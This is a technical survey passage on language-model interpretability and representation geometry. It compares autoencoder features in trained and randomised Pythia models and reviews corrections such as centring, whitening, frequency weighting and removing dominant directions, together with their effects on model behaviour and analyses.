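A feature can be easy to describe without reflecting anything the language model has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* tests this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in the same way that other studies compare probes on trained and random models. It compares each trained model with three randomised versions:

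- the model's own weights from before training;
- new random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained matrix;
- the same, but with the trained embedding and output matrices kept.

As a control, it also runs the trained model with the embedding at each position replaced by a new random vector, so a token never has the same vector twice.

The main experiments use TopK autoencoders with 64 features per dimension and *k* = 32, trained on 100 million tokens of web text. The language model Llama 3.1 70B reads passages in which a feature fires and describes the feature. Given this description and further passages with some tokens marked, it then judges whether the marks show where the feature fires. The score is the probability that the model rates a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

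The paper presents the scores as curves, each covering 100 randomly chosen features per autoencoder. In Pythia-6.9B, the curves of the trained and randomised models overlap, while the control stays close to 0.5. In the smallest models, the randomised versions score lower than the trained ones.

The control shows that high scores depend on each token having a fixed vector, since trained layers alone do not produce high scores. In a randomised model, every occurrence of "papers" still adds the same vector to the hidden state, and an autoencoder can devote a feature to it. Features from the untrained Pythia-6.9B are easy to describe because they fire on "papers", "trainers" or "Fest". The autoencoders for Pythia-6.9B have 262,144 features, about five for every vocabulary entry, while those for Pythia-70M have 32,768, fewer than one per entry. This may be why larger randomised models score better.

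The paper also measures how widely a feature's activity is spread over different tokens. The spread is low in every layer of the randomised models but increases with depth in the trained models. Only the trained model has features that fire on many different tokens and still match their descriptions well, a difference that is not visible in the average score.

Bricken and colleagues had already seen the same difference in 2023 by examining the features themselves. They shuffled the entries of every weight matrix in their one-layer transformer and trained an autoencoder on the resulting activations. Many of its features fired on a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of LaTeX documents or computer code, and they found no sensible interpretation for these. They concluded that training creates richer structure than the distribution of tokens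 does alone.

The two studies are compatible. Token identity can explain why features from a random model are easy to describe, but it can't explain the features of trained models that respond to a topic or a grammatical role across many words. It is unclear how much of a trained model's average score comes from single-token features. To find out, a researcher could compare trained and randomised models only on features whose activity is spread equally widely over tokens.

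Another problem with comparing explained variance between trained and random models is that the variance of their activations is distributed very differently. Delisle and Tan measured the top direction's share of the centred variance in Pythia-160M and three untrained copies on the same texts.

| Hidden states after | Trained (%) | Untrained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 5.0 | 4.5–4.9 |
| Layer 1 of 12 | 9.8 | 4.4–4.6 |
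| Layer 3 | 59.4 | 3.9–5.0 |
| Layer 4 | 92.7 | 3.8–4.9 |
| Layer 7 | 92.4 | 3.8–4.4 |
| Layer 10 | 78.1 | 4.1–4.6 |
| Layer 12 | 64.0 | 4.1–4.4 |
| Final normalisation | 6.0 | 3.9–4.1 |

In the untrained copies, the share is about the same after every layer as at the embedding. This fits the theory that an untrained model's centred ratio mainly reflects repeated tokens. In this model, training produces nearly all the concentration in the middle layers. Massive activations at the first position cannot account for all of it, because the trained model's share in the middle layer is still 88 per cent when that position is excluded.

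Suppose the top direction in a layer holds 92 per cent of the variance in the trained model and 4.5 per cent in the untrained one, and an autoencoder explains 95 per cent of the total variance in each. If it reconstructs the top direction perfectly in both, it misses 62 per cent of the remaining variance in the trained model and only 5 per cent in the untrained one.

### What to check in an autoencoder paper

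A paper that reports explained variance should also report the top direction's share, *w*, on the same tokens. Readers can then calculate the worst case for the rest of the reconstruction, because the unexplained fraction outside the top direction is at most the total unexplained fraction divided by 1 − *w*. If an autoencoder explains 99 per cent of the variance and the top direction holds 95 per cent, up to 20 per cent of the remaining variance could be unexplained. The length of the texts and the treatment of the first position matter for the same reason. If the paper rescales or whitens the data, readers need to know whether the error was measured on the original or the transformed vectors.

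The number of features in an autoencoder is hard to interpret without knowing what share of them ever fire. If many never do, the reader should check whether the researchers subtracted the mean activation, and then check the effective rank of the centred activations. Claims about the most important features need to be checked with a second training run that uses a different seed, ideally with the first token position excluded from the ranking.

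If a paper uses interpretability scores as evidence of what a model has learned, it should report the same scores for a randomised copy of the model, with the same autoencoder settings and texts. It should also report how many features fire on only one token. A description of such a feature is informative only if it predicts the feature's activity better than the rule "fires on this token".

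## Correction experiments: what happens when the dominant directions are removed

Deleting the strongest direction from a language model's hidden states sometimes does little harm. In the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, that direction holds 17 per cent of the variance, but *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) reports that deleting it raises perplexity by only about 6 per cent. In a smaller model of a different type, setting four coordinates to zero more than triples perplexity. Researchers can also correct recorded hidden states without feeding them back into the model, which leaves its predictions unchanged but can change what an analysis appears to show.

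### Four corrections

Most corrections use one of four operations or a combination of them. In the table, *x* is a hidden state, *μ* the average hidden state, *v*ᵢ the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix and *s*ⱼ the standard deviation of coordinate *j*. *U* has the eigenvectors as its columns, and Λ has the eigenvalues on its diagonal. The last two columns give the result for the earlier two-dimensional cloud, which has a variance of 5 in each coordinate and a covariance of 4.

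| Correction | Formula | Eigenvalues afterwards | Centred ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean | *x* − *μ* | 9 and 1 | 0.9 |
| Remove the top *k* directions (here *k* = 1) | *x* − *μ* − Σᵢ≤ₖ (*v*ᵢ · (*x* − *μ*))*v*ᵢ | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| Standardise each coordinate | (*x*ⱼ − *μ*ⱼ)/*s*ⱼ | 1.8 and 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Whiten | Λ^(−1/2) *U*ᵀ(*x* − *μ*) | 1 and 1 | 0.5 |

Subtracting the mean moves the cloud without changing its shape. Standardising does not help here either, because the two coordinates already have equal variances and the dominant direction runs diagonally between them. Whitening rotates the cloud so that its axes line up with the coordinates, then divides each coordinate by its standard deviation.

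*On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) describes a version of whitening that keeps only the strongest directions. In *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) remove the top direction of each text separately, without first subtracting the mean. That direction probably lies close to the text's own average vector, so removing it differs from removing a direction computed over many texts.

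### Weighting words by frequency

To correct a table of word vectors, a researcher must decide how much each word counts. The usual method counts each vocabulary entry once. *Zipfian Whitening* instead weights each word by its frequency *p*ᵢ when computing both the mean and the covariance matrix:

*μ* = Σ *p*ᵢ*e*ᵢ

Σ = Σ *p*ᵢ(*e*ᵢ − *μ*)(*e*ᵢ − *μ*)ᵀ

Suppose a language has three words:

| Word | Frequency | Vector | After subtracting the unweighted mean (1, 2) | After subtracting the weighted mean (3.15, 0.6) |
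|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 80% | (4, 0) | (3, −2) | (0.85, −0.6) |
| cat | 15% | (0, 3) | (−1, 1) | (−3.15, 2.4) |
| isotropy | 5% | (−1, 3) | (−2, 1) | (−4.15, 2.4) |

Subtracting the unweighted mean centres the vocabulary, but in a text with these frequencies the corrected vectors still average (2.15, −1.4). Subtracting the weighted mean removes this offset. It also leaves "the" with a vector of length 1.0 and "isotropy" with one of length 4.8, whereas subtracting the unweighted mean makes the vector for "the" the longest of the three. The weighted correction therefore gives rarer, more informative words more influence when a researcher adds up word vectors to represent a sentence.

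*Zipfian Whitening* tests the method on STS-B, a set of sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity. The scores measure how well the similarity of the sentence vectors matches these ratings, up to a maximum of 100.

| Vectors | Uncorrected | Centred, unweighted | Centred, weighted | Whitened, unweighted | Whitened, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 46.2 | 45.2 | 52.3 | 52.2 | 66.9 |
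| word2vec | 57.0 | 55.9 | 58.8 | 56.0 | 66.5 |
| BERT | 63.8 | 64.0 | 64.8 | 60.5 | 64.9 |
| RoBERTa | 60.8 | 60.3 | 61.3 | 61.3 | 65.6 |

Weighted whitening also beats removing the mean and the top directions, which scores 54.3 for GloVe and 57.0 for word2vec. The gains are smaller for BERT and RoBERTa, whose hidden states already depend on context.

Hidden states recorded from a text include each token as often as it occurs, so ordinary centring and whitening already weight tokens by frequency. To imitate the unweighted method for BERT and RoBERTa, the paper had to scale down the vectors of frequent tokens.

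The results do not show that isotropy itself causes the improvement, because the weighting also changes how much each word contributes to a sentence. The paper finds that a frequency-weighted measure of isotropy has a rank correlation of 0.90 with STS-B scores, while measures that count each word once have correlations with an absolute value of at most 0.22. However, the comparison includes vectors already corrected with the weighted method, and that correction raises both the isotropy measure and the STS-B score.

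### Subtracting the mean in four-bit training

Training with four-bit numbers saves memory and time, but a large average hidden state increases the rounding error. In the format that Cao and colleagues used, a number can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with either sign, and each block of numbers shares a scale. If the largest entry in a block is 60, the scale is 10, the smallest non-zero value is 5, and every entry below 2.5 in magnitude becomes zero. If the large entry belongs to a coordinate that averages 59, subtracting the average leaves 1, and the block can use a much finer scale.

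Cao and colleagues round the mean and the remainder separately, and then add their contributions back together. For a weight matrix *W*,

*xW* = *μW* + (*x* − *μ*)*W*

Splitting a set of vectors into their mean and a remainder for each vector doesn't change what the model computes, apart from rounding. The same split works for the weight gradients, which are computed by multiplying two sets of vectors. Splitting both sets gives four terms, but the two that combine a mean with remainders are zero because the remainders in each set sum to zero.

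They trained a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, and one with 7 billion parameters, 1.5 billion of them active for each token, on 50 billion tokens. They compared their method with 16-bit training, plain four-bit training and an NVIDIA method that uses a Hadamard transform to mix small groups of coordinates and spread out large values.

| Training method | Smaller model, loss | Smaller model, task average (%) | Larger model, loss | Larger model, task average (%) |
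|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.780 | 51.03 | 2.824 | 56.93 |
| Four-bit | 2.855 | 49.77 | 2.853 | 55.56 |
| Four-bit, Hadamard | 2.837 | 50.05 | 2.855 | 55.45 |
| Four-bit, mean split off | 2.813 | 50.14 | 2.847 | 56.22 |
| Four-bit, both | 2.806 | 50.30 | – | – |

Splitting off the mean closed 56 per cent of the loss gap between four-bit and 16-bit training in the smaller model, but only about a fifth in the larger one. The task scores are less conclusive. On three of the six tasks, the smaller four-bit model with the mean split off scored slightly higher than its 16-bit counterpart, probably by chance. Its lead of 0.09 points over the same model trained with the Hadamard method could also be chance.

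The method added about 2 per cent to the time per training step, compared with about 7 per cent for the Hadamard method. Cao and colleagues measured these times on hardware that supports four-bit arithmetic, but simulated that arithmetic in the long training runs.

### Deleting directions from a working model

Subtracting the mean without adding it back changes a model's predictions. In the last layer, the output matrix *W* turns the hidden state *h* into token scores, so

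*W*(*h* − *μ*) = *Wh* − *Wμ*

The correction *Wμ* is the same at every position, but it differs between vocabulary tokens, so softmax does not cancel it. Suppose the mean adds 3 to the score of "the" and nothing to the score of a rare word. Removing the mean then lowers the odds of "the" against that word by a factor of e³, or about 20. Adding *Wμ* back to the scores would restore them exactly.

Macocco and colleagues set the outlier dimensions of the last layer to zero. In Pythia-12B, the rank correlation between a token's general frequency and how often the model predicts it then fell from 0.70 to 0.53. Zeroing a coordinate removes both its average and its variation, so the experiment does not show whether the drop came from losing the average, the variation or both.

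*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two interventions in models that combine ordinary attention with a variant that needs less computation. It either sets the four coordinates with the largest activations to zero or replaces each coordinate's value with its average over the preceding text. As a control, it sets four random coordinates to zero, which leaves the models close to normal.

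| Model | Intervention | Everyday physics questions, accuracy (%) | Science questions, accuracy (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 340 million parameters | four largest, zero | 63.9 | 52.7 | 52.0 |
| | four largest, average | 63.6 | 54.5 | 20.0 |
| | four random, zero | 67.4 | 58.0 | 14.6 |
| 1.3 billion parameters | four largest, zero | 66.4 | 49.4 | 14.7 |
| | four largest, average | 68.4 | 62.0 | 14.9 |
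| | four random, zero | 73.3 | 72.3 | 9.5 |

In the smaller model, replacing these coordinates with their average avoids 86 per cent of the increase in perplexity caused by removing them. In the larger model, it avoids none of the increase, although it improves accuracy on science questions. The larger model's predictions therefore depend on how these coordinates vary.

*Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* deletes directions from the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B in order of variance. The top eight hold 49 per cent of the variance, and deleting them all raises perplexity by about a third. Deleting the second to eighth does about twice as much damage per unit of variance as deleting the first. Keeping only the top 128 of the 3,584 directions ruins the prediction of content words, and the model performs almost normally only with about 2,048. These figures come from one Wikipedia passage, but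 they show why a model can still work without its strongest direction and yet fail with only the strong ones.

*Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports a similar failure. In GPT-2, two of the 768 dimensions hold 90 per cent of the variance after the third block, yet keeping only high-variance directions destroys the predictions. The paper explains this with the formula

importance = variance × sensitivity

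where sensitivity is how strongly the output reacts to a small change along a direction. It also reports that sensitivity is roughly the same in all directions, and concludes that importance is spread widely. But if sensitivity were uniform, importance would be proportional to variance and just as concentrated. A more likely explanation is that the formula fails for very large activations. Normalisation limits their effect, so the response to a small change is a poor guide to what happens when a researcher removes the whole activation.

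*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that, in all ten models tested, changes along the directions that the output matrix amplifies least alter the most probable token more often than random changes of equal length. These directions are weak in the output matrix, but the hidden states may still vary a great deal along them.

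Other experiments remove the source of the concentration. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues stopped the first MLP of Llama 3 8B from adding its output to the first token's hidden state. No massive activation formed, and the attention sinks disappeared at every depth. The entropy of the singular-value spectrum, their measure of concentration, stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02. If they computed this entropy from shares of energy, 0.5 bits still means that one direction holds at least 89 per cent of the energy. The massive activation would then account for only the last increase in concentration, while something else, perhaps the mean, keeps the uncentred ratio high.

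Removing dominant directions can also change the form of a model's answers. In one example from *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025), removing the top direction at layer 12 made the model answer a multiple-choice question directly, while removing the top three made it discuss every option. A test that only scores the final answer could miss such a change. However, we can't tell from a single example what these directions do in general.

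A model may adapt to a correction applied during fine-tuning. Wang, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned models with their correction in the last layer and tested them on eight tasks. Accuracy on ordinary text stayed close to that of uncorrected models, and the models became more robust to small wording changes designed to cause errors. Removing more than one direction sharply lowered accuracy. Their method also changes how the model combines token vectors into a sentence vector, so removing the direction may not account for all the gain in robustness.

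### The case for keeping anisotropy

Rudman and Eickhoff tested whether fine-tuned models do better with more or less isotropy. They added a penalty to the training loss:

loss = cross-entropy + λ(1 − IsoScore*)

The penalty pushes the hidden states of all layers towards isotropy when its weight λ is positive, and away from it when λ is negative. BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT were fine-tuned on nine tasks, with five random seeds each. With a negative λ, the average score was higher than without the penalty in 21 of the 27 combinations of model and task, equal in one and lower in five.

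Most of the gains were below one percentage point. Rudman and Eickhoff also tried several strengths and settings of the penalty, which gave this method more chances of a good result than training without the penalty. The overall trend is better evidence, since scores tended to fall as isotropy rose when they varied λ from −5 to 5, most clearly in question answering, textual entailment and sentence similarity.

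They also tested a penalty on average cosine similarity, proposed by Gao and colleagues, which lowered the score in 20 of the 27 combinations. The penalty moved the mean of the hidden states but did not make them isotropic. On one task, IsoScore* was at most 0.007 in all three models. The result is better evidence about removing a shared offset during fine-tuning than about equalising variance.

Weighted whitening improved performance on sentence similarity tasks when vectors were compared directly, but increasing isotropy in fine-tuned models reduced it. A fine-tuned model can learn which directions to use and how much weight to give them, whereas cosine similarity compares the vectors without adjusting them.

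Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024), in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, give a mathematical reason for preferring anisotropy. A classifier works best when vectors of the same class are close together and those of different classes are far apart. They argue that isotropy requires all vectors to be far apart, including those of the same class. When they adjusted sentence and word vectors to fit four classification tasks, the clusters became clearer and IsoScore fell, with correlations of −0.81 to −0.98 between the two.

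The argument is too strong as a general rule. Four tight clusters at the corners of a square, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), have equal variance in every direction and are therefore perfectly isotropic. The conflict comes from having few classes in many dimensions. If each of *c* classes shrinks to a single point, the points span at most *c* − 1 dimensions, and IsoScore* can be at most

(*c* − 2)/(*d* − 1)

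With 768 dimensions, this is 0 for two classes and 0.01 for ten. A film-review classifier with perfect clusters must therefore produce anisotropic vectors. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, far more than it has dimensions, so the argument does not imply that its last hidden states must be anisotropic. Mickus and colleagues measured the vectors they had optimised rather than new data, and they note that isotropy might still help a model generalise.

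They expect isotropy to be more useful in tasks that rank items by similarity. Outside language, Shelim, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is isotropy a good proxy for generalization in time series forecasting*, studied five transformer models on 22 numerical datasets and found that isotropy was associated with better forecasts. However, they define isotropy partly through cosine similarity, which depends on the mean, so their result does not directly contradict that of Rudman and Eickhoff.

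### When a correction is safe

Subtracting one overall mean from recorded hidden states is safe for many analyses. It leaves the distances between them unchanged, and an unpenalised linear probe can offset the shift with its intercept. Cosine similarities do change, which is usually the purpose. Subtracting a separate mean from each group is riskier. If a researcher centres English and French texts separately, the difference between their averages disappears, and this may be the difference the study was meant to measure.

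Removing top directions is riskier because it destroys whatever they encode. If the top direction comes from the first token position, excluding that position is a more precise correction. Otherwise, a probe on the removed directions can show whether they contain the property of interest. Removing many directions may also add little benefit. In an autoencoder experiment on Pythia-160M, Delisle and Tan found that removing one direction raised the share of important features that matched across seeds from 4 to 86 per cent. Removing 2 to 50 directions gave 74 to 90 per cent.

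Whitening carries the greatest risk of magnifying noise. Suppose 20 directions of a 768-dimensional hidden state carry information and have a variance of 1, while the other 748 contain only noise and have a variance of 0.0001. Noise accounts for 0.4 per cent of the total variance before whitening and 97 per cent afterwards, so distances and cosines then mostly reflect noise. In a real model, however, the weak directions may also carry information, as the probes on Qwen3-8B showed, so researchers cannot assume they are all noise.

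A second problem is that small samples underestimate the smallest eigenvalues. If researchers estimate the covariance matrix of perfectly isotropic 768-dimensional data from 1,536 independent samples, the smallest estimated eigenvalue will be about 0.09 times the true value and the largest about 2.9 times, by the Marchenko–Pastur law. Whitening new isotropic data with this estimate would make them anisotropic, with about 34 times as much variance along one direction as along another.

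*Zipfian Whitening* also warns about dividing by very small singular values. One remedy is to drop the weakest directions before whitening. Another is shrinkage, which *Compression Hacking* (2025) includes among the standard corrections. In its simplest form, it replaces each eigenvalue λᵢ with

(1 − ζ)λᵢ + ζλ̄

where λ̄ is the average eigenvalue and ζ a number between 0 and 1. This keeps the smallest values away from zero, at the price of leaving some anisotropy in place.

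*Generative Giants, Retrieval Weaklings* (2025) reports that a correction based on whitening consistently improved similarity searches across text and images, without further training. These searches have correct answers, so researchers can check whether the correction works.

A changed result is hard to interpret when a test has no correct answers to check it against. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) applies whitening to tests of social bias, which compare how similar two groups of words are to words with positive or negative meanings. For GPT-2, whitening changed whether the result was statistically significant in five of ten tests. In a test about health, the effect size rose from −0.01 to 1.55. The paper concludes that whitening uncovered a hidden association, but whitening could also change the result by magnifying noise in a few dozen word vectors. Repeating the test with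 different words and several values of ζ would help to distinguish these explanations.

Whitening also erases real differences in scale. If hidden states vary ten times as much between topics as between tenses, whitening gives both differences equal weight. Whitening the hidden states of a trained model and its untrained copy separately gives both a centred ratio of 1/*d*, so comparing their concentration requires the uncorrected variances.
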